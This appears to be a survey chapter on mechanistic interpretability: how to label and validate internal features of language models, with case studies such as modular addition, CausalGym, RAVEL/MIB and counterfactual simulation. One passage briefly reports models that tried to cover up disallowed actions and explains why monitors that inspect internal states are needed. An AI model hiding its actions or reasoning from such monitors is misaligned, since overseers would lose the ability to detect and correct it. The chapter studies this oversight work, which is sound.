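| Text so far | "Plural subject" | "Verb should be plural" | "Noun ending in s" |
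|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | High | High | High |
| The children near the door | High | High | Low |
| The news on the radio | Low | Low | High |
| The keys to the cabinet will | High | Low | High |

In the last row, the next word could be "be" whether the subject is singular or plural, so no plural verb is due.

To tell the labels apart by their effect on the output, a researcher can compare two texts that have the same value under one label and different values under another. For example, neither "The children near the door" nor "The child near the door" contains a noun ending in s. If the pattern only records such nouns, swapping it between the two texts should have no effect on the output. If the swap changes "are" to "is", that label is wrong.

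A pronoun can distinguish the other two. A researcher can take the pattern from "The key to the cabinet vanished, and nobody could find" and copy it into the same sentence with "keys", at the noun and at every later word. If the model's next word changes from "them" to "it", the pattern does more than prepare a plural verb. If the model still produces "them", that would be weaker evidence that the pattern only prepares the verb, since the model might keep another copy of the noun's number for pronouns.

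Even the label "plural subject" is ambiguous, because the pattern could represent grammatical number or the presence of more than one object. These differ in "the scissors on the desk", which takes "are" even when there is only one pair. More tests can separate these two meanings too, but a finite set of tests can't rule out every label that differs only on untested sentences.

### What makes a label right

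Philosophers call the difficulty behind Harding's misrepresentation criterion the disjunction problem. The dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* illustrates it with someone who sees a cow at night and takes it for a horse. If the person's mental state meant "horse, or cow at night", the person would not be mistaken. Philosophers have proposed several standards for deciding when such a state is wrong.

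One way to decide what a state represents is to look at its causal role. A comment on a dialogue about a person who takes a cow for a horse at night suggests that this is a mistake if it leads to bad predictions, such as expecting to see a horse in the beam of a flashlight. If the person thought that brown fur and black-and-white spots were equally likely, "horse, or cow at night" might be the right description of the state. One could apply the same test to a model that writes "The key to the cabinets are missing". If the model then refers to the key as "them", it has probably represented the subject as plural, but if it writes "it", the error may concern only the verb.

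Another standard, success, counts only the correlations that explain why a system does well at its task. Tracking nouns ending in s helps a model choose verbs only because such nouns are often plural subjects, and it would lead to the wrong verb after "news". The success standard therefore favours the label "plural subject" over "noun ending in s". It doesn't help much in choosing between "plural subject" and "verb should be plural", because both explain why the model correctly writes "are".

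According to teleosemantics, what a representation means depends on its history. The dialogue's example is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so pumping is the heart's function, even in a heart that fails to pump. Likewise, a pattern in a model would represent horses if training shaped it to respond to horses, even if it sometimes responds to cows. To find out what the pattern represents, a researcher would have to study the training as well as the finished model.

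Frances Egan holds the more modest view that a state's contents are posits of a theory rather than facts about the state itself. Wu (2026) discusses this view and several others in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, and argues that the leading theories can't explain how a system first comes to have representations, because they assume a system already organized to represent things. How representations first arise is part of what people want to know about language models.

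Causal role is a practical basis for choosing a label because researchers can test it directly in a finished model. It also fits the definition at the start of this section. But two labels can fit all the test results equally well and still imply different things about the world outside the text.

### Text or world

Teleosemantics has an awkward consequence for language models, because pre-training rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. If most writers thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would reward "Sydney", although the capital would still be Canberra. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) concludes that the internal states of pre-trained models represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts them towards what people believe. It also argues that understanding doesn't require states directed at the world, so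 it doesn't conclude that models lack understanding.

*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that a model that only processes text has contact with the world only through the people who supply its training data and feedback. Because those people can be wrong, the paper concludes that the model's states are not guaranteed to represent the world.

One reply is that people depend on text too. Most of us know about Cleopatra only from what others have written, yet we can think about her. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) accepts this reply for theories based on causal links, but notes that teleosemantics also requires the model to have a function that involves the world. It reports a suggestion by Coelho Mollo and Millière that fine-tuning can provide such a function by pushing the model to match its outputs to the facts. Defenders of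 the objection can answer that human raters reward outputs they believe are true. This answer is less convincing when a program checks the outputs, for example by running code the model wrote.

Other theories don't require a history of selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that internal states represent the world according to several leading theories, including those based on information and on shared structure. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that shared structure alone is not enough, but considers it a real empirical possibility that models trained on text represent things in the world.

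This dispute hardly affects the label "plural subject", since grammatical number is a property of the text. It matters more for "true", because a pattern for truth and a pattern for what people usually write would match wherever people are right. A similar problem appeared in the opposite-day experiment, where a direction that seemed to track the correct answer turned out to track the expected one.

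### Patterns without a name

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* expects that some features won't correspond to any human concept, because training only rewards distinctions that help with prediction. But a feature that English has no word for can still be described with a phrase, such as "green, as part of a hex code". In Othello-GPT, the useful labels were "mine" and "yours", ordinary words that the first researchers hadn't tried.

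Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that labels based on promoted tokens can only describe what the model's vocabulary can express, so these labels may fail for a feature that records a token's position in the text. A formula might describe such a feature better than any phrase. If no short phrase or formula predicts both the feature's inputs and its effects, the feature is uninterpretable by the definition used here, even if the model depends on it.

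Researchers disagree about how often a human label states a representation's causal role. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. testingthewaters (2026) replies in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the field set out to explain and anticipate behaviour in unexpected situations. Labels that work on ordinary text could still fail in those situations.

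*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) offers some practical evidence for labelled neurons. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by both what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

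### Translating states into text

Newer tools describe a whole state at once instead of labelling one feature at a time. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. The first turns an internal state h into a short text, and the second turns that text back into a state ĥ. Training reduces the average squared distance between h and ĥ, and the researchers report

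variance explained = 1 − average squared distance / variance of the states

The result is 0 if the second model always returns the average state and 1 if it rebuilds every state perfectly. The trained pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or readable. The two models could develop a private code in which, for example, "teapot" means a plural subject. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on ordinary summaries and then penalized large departures from that style. The explanations are readable but contain invented details. For a text about a dynasty, an explanation might name a king the text never mentions. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

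Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether editing an explanation could change the model's output. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The explanation of the model's state at the end of that line suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They rewrote the explanation to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into states and steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" as the most common new endings. The result shows that the text can be translated into an effective edit. It is weaker evidence that the model had been planning "rabbit", since a push towards "mouse" might work without such a plan. However, earlier work on another Claude model had found this kind of planning by other methods.

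The explanations have also led to discoveries that researchers could check independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, which led researchers to faulty training data where English prompts were paired with untranslated foreign-language answers.

Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts in a state as a list of words. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version that removes noise and filters out spurious words.

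Anthropic, which develops Claude, now has more immediate uses for tools that read internal states. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them down into components. As of December 2026, it prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only their text may miss problems. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal states directly. The team also investigates cases in which models have misbehaved, for example by trying to cover up disallowed actions, and these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

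## A combined account and its test on existing cases

Anyone investigating why a model misbehaved has to decide how much evidence is enough to conclude that a particular internal pattern caused it. Researchers have proposed conditions for this one at a time, often after finding a gap in an earlier test. The table combines these conditions into one list, which no single author proposed.

| Condition | Test | What would refute it |
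|---|---|---|
| **Information:** the state carries the property. | A probe predicts the property on new inputs and beats its own score on control labels. | The probe does no better than on the controls. |
| **Use:** the output depends on the pattern. | Swapping the pattern changes the output as predicted, and removing it harms the task. | Removing the pattern and any backups leaves the output unchanged. |
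| **Specific effect:** only the target property changes. | After the swap, researchers also check the model's other properties. | Tense, topic or fluency changes too. |
| **Normal route:** the effect runs through a pathway that ordinary inputs use. | Researchers ablate what the swap reads separately from what it changes. | The model does the task just as well without the part that the swap reads. |
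| **Stability:** the pattern keeps its content and role. | The same direction is tried, without refitting, on a range of inputs chosen beforehand. | The direction fails or reverses somewhere in that range. |
| **Lawful joint effects:** the pattern combines with others by a rule. | Researchers make two changes at once and compare the output with the algorithm's. | Each change works alone, but together they give an output the algorithm doesn't predict. |
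| **Correct label:** the name fits both sides. | Researchers write the label down first, then predict which inputs activate the pattern and what changing it does. | A rival label predicts either side better. |

The first two conditions come from Harding's work, as does much of the third, which draws on her requirement that an ablation leave other properties alone. The condition about the normal route is needed because parasite features pass swap tests. The reversal of the factuality direction in Gemma shows why stability needs its own test. The tag swaps in entity binding are a good example of lawful joint effects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, proposes a different, five-dimensional framework for evaluating such claims.

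### Why an average won't do

Each of these conditions rules out a different rival explanation, so more evidence for one can't make up for a failure on another. A claim that scores 1 on six conditions and 0 on the normal route averages 0.86, even though the model doesn't work in the way the claim describes. In the case of the carried one, a thousand more successful swaps would not have shown that the model carries.

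The conditions also have to hold for the same inputs. If each of the seven holds for 90% of inputs and the failures never overlap, all seven hold together for only 30%. Researchers who tested each condition on different sentences could measure 90% every time and not notice that so few inputs meet all seven.

A claim that fails a condition can sometimes be revised rather than abandoned. If a direction works only in short sentences, the researcher can restrict the claim to short sentences. If a rival label fits better, the researcher can rename the pattern. A pattern without lawful joint effects may still be a representation, but not a reusable part of a larger one. Failing on use or on the normal route is more serious, because it leaves at most a correlation or, if steering works, a way to control the output.

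### Is the list too strict?

A company that wants to detect dangerous requests might object that it needs a detector that works, not a complete theory. In 2025, Neel Nanda and others defended a version of this view called pragmatic interpretability, which holds that researchers should choose practical test tasks and judge their methods by the results. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed there but fail in the situation that matters. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoder features, which did well in training and then failed on different data.

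They also accept that different uses need different guarantees. A yes/no classifier works even if someone stretches or mixes the coordinates of the state, as long as a flat boundary still separates the two classes. Steering needs at least a block of coordinates that belongs to the concept, and editing a single piece of knowledge needs the individual coordinates.

The objection is right about the claim that "this alarm catches most dangerous requests of these kinds". That claim requires only information and stability, so the alarm can be useful even if the model ignores the pattern. The full list applies to the stronger claim that the model acts as it does because it represents the request as dangerous.

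However, whether the model uses a pattern also matters for monitoring. Nobody can test an alarm on every kind of request, and a pattern that the model uses is more likely to keep predicting the behaviour on untested kinds.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow a norm from econometrics, where authors who claim that one thing causes another state the assumptions under which their evidence would show it. They ask authors in interpretability to do five things:

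1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, run a test that could refute it, analyse what happens if it is wrong, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

For an interchange intervention on "The keys to the cabinet", the list would include the assumptions that the swap doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway and that the logit difference between "is" and "are" captures the behaviour of interest. Lin and Liu's statement that "Validation is not identification" applies here, because a high success rate for swaps doesn't test either assumption.

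They audited ten well-known papers and found no section devoted to such assumptions, although six papers discussed them in part. Eight relied fully or partly on a score, such as the success rate of an alignment search, in place of the missing assumptions. They chose the papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so these numbers aren't estimates for the whole field. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but that result means little because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details.

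Joshi and colleagues provide better evidence of a gap between what papers claim and what their methods support. They annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could interpret roughly half of the claims as stronger than the method justifies. They attribute this mainly to unsettled terminology, such as "encodes", which can be read as causal or non-causal.

Disclosure is limited because authors can only list assumptions they have thought of. For example, few people worried about dormant pathways until someone demonstrated an illusion that used one. Lin and Liu also acknowledge that the sections could become boilerplate, and ask reviewers to look for real tests.

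### Held-out tests and controls

The researcher should also test the pattern on inputs and interventions that were not used to find it. New inputs alone may be too easy a test, as the flexible maps for untrained Pythia models showed. Held-out interventions are less common than held-out inputs. To use one, a researcher could, for example, fit a direction by changing "is" to "are" and then check whether it also changes "was" to "were".

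Researchers can tell how much of a result comes from the method by comparing it with results from random directions and from the same search on an untrained copy of the model. Random directions alone aren't enough, because a powerful search can easily find directions that outperform random ones even in an untrained model.

### How sure is 92%?

Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as a single number, such as 92%. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adds a guaranteed margin of error. The researcher first declares which inputs and which interventions the claim covers, and how often each kind occurs. The true value is then the average score over that whole population. If the researcher fixes the number of swaps, n, in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ

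|measured average − true average| ≤ √(log(2/δ) / 2n)

For 1,000 swaps and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so the true value is probably between 87.7% and 96.3%.

In practice, people look at the results as they come in and stop when they are satisfied, which invalidates this guarantee. One solution is to replace δ after the nth swap with

6δ / (π²n²)

These values add up to δ over all n, so the margins hold for every n simultaneously, no matter when the researcher stops. This makes the margin wider, at 9.5 points after 1,000 swaps.

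Asiaee also uses a more efficient method based on betting. For each possible true average m, an imaginary gambler bets against m and multiplies their capital after each swap by

1 + λ(score − m)

where λ is a stake chosen from past results. If m is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting capital. The researcher can therefore discard any m for which that happens. When scores vary little, this rules out wrong values quickly.

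Asiaee applied both methods to circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. Each circuit's score was the share of normal behaviour recovered when its attention heads were restored in a corrupted run. A circuit of 13 heads recovered 97.2% on average. The betting method needed 102 samples to certify a score of at least 90%, and the simpler method needed 1,875. A circuit of three heads recovered 96.4% and needed 110 samples.

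The choice of interventions can matter far more than the margin. Asiaee simplified a network that recognizes handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The simplified network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. A claim of 99% faithfulness is therefore incomplete unless the researcher also says which swaps it refers to.

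The method lets a researcher concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, and it corrects the average by weighting each result. If a type of swap makes up 10% of the declared population but 40% of the tests, each of its results gets a weight of 1/4. In one experiment, concentrating the tests this way raised the number of samples needed to certify a good result from 64 to 131, but Asiaee found it useful for discovering failures. A researcher who searches 100 layers and positions and reports the best also has to correct for the search, for example by using δ/100 for each place.

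Asiaee makes clear that none of this shows whether the explanation is right. With enough swaps, the method would also certify the parasitic carry feature.

### Addition on a circle

The best-understood positive case is a small transformer that adds numbers the way we add hours on a clock. Nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock, because the count starts again at 12. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied networks trained on this kind of task. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the model had one layer, and the count started again at 113.

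The researchers were studying grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later suddenly starts to get new ones right. They worked out the algorithm the network had learned. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes it as turning each number into a rotation and combining the two rotations. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, a full circle plus 60 degrees, which is two o'clock.

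The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with rules from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It does this for circles with several frequencies. At frequency k, the number a has the angle 2πka/113. A possible answer c then gets a score of roughly

score of c = sum over frequencies k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Every term is 1 when c is the right answer. A single frequency would separate the answers poorly, since at k = 1 the number next to the right answer scores 0.998. When the frequency k = 20 is added, the right answer scores 2 and its neighbour scores 1.44.

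Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by examining the weights and activations and by ablating individual frequencies. They also divided training into memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. The rotation algorithm developed gradually before the sudden improvement, while memorized answers still interfered with it. The improvement came during cleanup, as the network removed the memorizing components. A mechanism can therefore exist for some time before it determines the network's outputs.

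This case meets most of the conditions. Information and use have direct support, and the evidence for the normal route is unusually good because the researchers read the algorithm from the trained weights instead of searching for an edit that works. The trigonometric rule describes how the two inputs combine. With only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, stability is easier to establish than usual. The ablations test for a specific effect less directly than they could. A more direct test would rotate only the first number's points by the equivalent of 5 and check that the answer always rises by 5.

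The same account doesn't extend automatically to other arithmetic. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that a few frequencies dominate in networks that add, while networks that multiply tend to have weights biased towards either sines or cosines. Some other operations have no known exact algorithm to compare the network with. The account is even harder to apply to language models, because they have many layers, perform many tasks, and take more inputs than anyone can list.

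### Subject and verb in CausalGym

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, tested subject–verb agreement as one of 29 linguistic tasks. They used pairs such as "The guard behind the managers" and "The guards behind the managers", which differ only in the number of the subject. For each pair, they took the reading along a single direction from one sentence, copied it into the other, and calculated

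effect = log [ (p(is) / p(are) before the swap) × (p(are) / p(is) after the swap) ]

for a sentence that should continue with "is". An effect of 0 means that the swap did nothing. An effect of 3.28 means that it multiplied the odds of the other verb by about 27.

They used several methods to find the direction, including a linear probe, the difference between the average states, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which is trained to change the output. To see how much of DAS's effect comes from this training, they repeated the experiment with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give" in place of "is" and "are". Selectivity is the normal effect minus the effect on the arbitrary words. The table shows the results for a Pythia model with 31 million parameters, tested on sentences with a prepositional phrase. For each layer, they used the position with the strongest result, then averaged over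 layers.

| Direction | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 3.62 | 2.87 |
| Linear probe | 3.28 | 4.80 |
| Difference of averages | 2.37 | 3.48 |
| Random | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Whole state | 3.31 | 4.92 |

DAS had the largest effect, but it could also make grammatical number control whether the model favoured "dog" or "give", which are arbitrary words. The contrast between DAS and the probe was greater in larger models. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, averaged over all tasks, DAS had an effect of 9.95 and a selectivity of only 2.48, while the probe had an effect of 3.42 and a selectivity of 3.79. The probe's selectivity was higher than its effect because its swap moved the odds of the arbitrary words in the opposite direction. In another experiment, DAS found effects in an untrained model.

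These results are good evidence that the state contains the subject's grammatical number and that changing it changes the verb. The probe's direction provides the more convincing evidence because nobody trained it to affect the output. But the score compares only two verbs, so it wouldn't reveal a change in tense or meaning. The experiments also don't test ablations or make two changes at once.

The researchers fitted new directions for each type of sentence, so they did not test whether a direction is stable across types. CausalGym allows a stricter test because some of its tasks require a reflexive pronoun, as in "The farmers behind the actors embarrassed themselves". One could take the direction fitted on the verb sentences and, without refitting it, try to use it to change "themselves" to "himself". Success would support the claim that the direction is stable, and that it represents "plural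 subject" rather than "plural verb due".

### Moving a city to another country

A language model can give the country, continent and language of Paris. *RAVEL* (2024) introduced a test of whether researchers can change one such attribute in the model and leave the others alone. If they copy the country from Tokyo to Paris, the model should output that Paris is in Japan but still output that people there speak French. In Llama 2 7B, a version of DAS trained both to change the chosen attribute and to preserve the others worked best, and some attributes were harder to separate than others.

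Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on newer models in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Half of their prompts test the attribute that the swap should change, and the other half test a different attribute, for which the answer should stay the same. An edit that does nothing therefore scores about 50%. So does one that replaces everything about the city, unless the two cities share some attributes. The table gives the score at the best layer.

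| Attribute | Gemma 2 2B, DAS | Gemma 2 2B, whole state | Llama 3.1 8B, DAS | Llama 3.1 8B, whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 85% | 62% | 83% | 62% |
| Country | 67% | 57% | 64% | 53% |
| Language | 70% | 56% | 70% | 57% |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that the attributes can generally be separated. That seems fair for the continent, but the country scores of 67% and 64% are not far above what an edit with no effect would score. The edits to the country don't meet the standard of a specific effect in either model, at least with a linear subspace. The combined score also doesn't show whether the swaps failed to change the country or changed other attributes along with it.

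A failure here might reflect how the model works. If the model stored only the country and derived the continent from it, changing Paris's country to Japan should also change its continent to Asia. The benchmark would count that as a mistake because its algorithm treats the attributes as separate variables. The wrong algorithm and a poor search would therefore produce similar scores.

### Positions, letters and carried ones

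MIB's clearest success is on multiple-choice questions. A typical prompt contains a statement that a box is brown, a question about its colour, and the options grey, black, white and brown, labelled A to D. According to the proposed algorithm, the model first computes the position of the right answer (fourth) and then looks up the letter at that position (D).

To separate the two steps, Mueller and colleagues used source prompts with different letters and a different order. If the right answer in the source is second and has the letter R, copying its position into the original prompt should give B, the second letter in that prompt, while copying its letter should give R. At the best layer, DAS moved the position correctly in 93% of cases in Gemma 2 2B, 91% in Llama 3.1 8B and 100% in Qwen 2.5 0.5B. On easy school science questions, the figures were 88% for Gemma and 84% for Llama.

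These swaps are also evidence of a lawful joint effect, because the output has to combine the source's position with the letters of the original prompt. They support the label "position" over "letter", since the two labels imply different outputs and the model produces the one that "position" implies. However, the colour task has only about 100 examples. The researchers also left out all prompts that the model answered incorrectly, so the results don't show whether a wrong position explains the model's mistakes.

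The benchmark's methods failed to find the carried one in two-digit addition. At its best layer, DAS scored 35% in Gemma, no better than chance, and 65% in Llama. Mueller and colleagues suggested that the models might have no carry variable or might store it non-linearly, and wrote that beating these scores would take "genuine progress". The parasite feature later beat the scores without locating a carry that the model uses, so a wrong explanation can score well on a benchmark based on swaps alone.

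The next table applies the list to all four cases. The marks refer only to the experiments described here, and "met" means that the evidence supports the condition for the inputs tested.

| Condition | Modular addition | Verb number (CausalGym) | Country (RAVEL in MIB) | Answer position (MIB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Use | Met | Met by swaps; ablation untested | Weakly met by swaps; ablation untested | Met by swaps; ablation untested |
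| Specific effect | Untested | Untested | Failed | Met for position and letter |
| Normal route | Met | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Stability | Met | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Joint effects | Met | Untested | Untested | Met |
| Label | Met | Untested against close rivals | Untested against close rivals | Met |

For stability, "untested" means that nobody tested a fitted direction on a clearly different kind of input, though all three benchmarks use new examples of the same kind. The normal route is also untested in every language model in the table. Swaps are much easier to run than the tests for these two conditions, which is probably why they are so common.

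### Predicting when a model will be wrong

If an internal account describes how a model gets its answers, it should help predict when the model will fail. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. Their study is the best available test of whether such an account is worth the effort, because it uses the account on inputs that were not used to build it.

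In PriceTag, one of their tasks, the model has to decide whether an item's price lies between two bounds, which means checking it against each bound. The researchers found where the model represents the results of these checks on ordinary prompts, then changed an irrelevant detail, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. The model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%, and the aim was to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

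Their main method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and record its answer and the value of the located variable.
2. Copy that value into several ordinary prompts that the model is known to answer correctly.
3. Count how often the outputs are those that the algorithm predicts for the copied value.

score = swaps with the predicted output / all swaps

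A high score suggests the model computed the variable in its usual way, so its answer to the new prompt is probably right, whereas a low score suggests it reached its answer in some other way.

Huang and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods. The first uses the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its own answer. The second trains a probe on the state at the last word of the prompt to predict whether the answer will be right. The table shows five of the ten changes they tested and, for confidence, the best of four variants. Each score is the probability that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

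| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, other currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect objects, names in another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| City attributes, other examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| General knowledge (MMLU), added distraction | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
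| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes. On ordinary prompts, the probe for PriceTag scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907, so a comparison on those prompts alone would have favored the probe. When the currency changed, the probe's score fell to 0.627.

Locating the right variables explains only part of counterfactual simulation's advantage. A probe trained on those variables also scored 0.955 on ordinary PriceTag prompts but fell to 0.693 with the new currency. The probe had learned which states went with correct answers in the training data, whereas counterfactual simulation checks whether the variable still has its usual effect on the rest of the model.

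Somebody has to propose an algorithm and find its variables before the method can be used, and each prediction requires several extra runs of the model. The method also helps less when the algorithm is vague. MMLU covers subjects from abstract algebra to international law, and the account of how the model answers describes little more than the multiple-choice format. On ordinary MMLU questions, the model's confidence was a slightly better guide (0.810 against 0.785) and takes almost no extra computation. The extra work seems justified for a narrow task with a known algorithm and changing inputs, but for open-ended use of a chatbot, nobody has an algorithm to start from.

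Huang and colleagues also compared the IIA of different locations in the model with how well each location predicted whether the model's answer was right. The two generally rose together, but not when IIA was close to 100%. Some states in early layers passed nearly every swap and still predicted poorly. The researchers suspect that the model computes these easy early variables correctly whether or not its final answer is right. When two locations have similar IIA, they suggest preferring the one that better predicts the model's mistakes. Nobody has yet run the same comparison on a known parasite feature to test whether this kind of prediction can also detect a false route.
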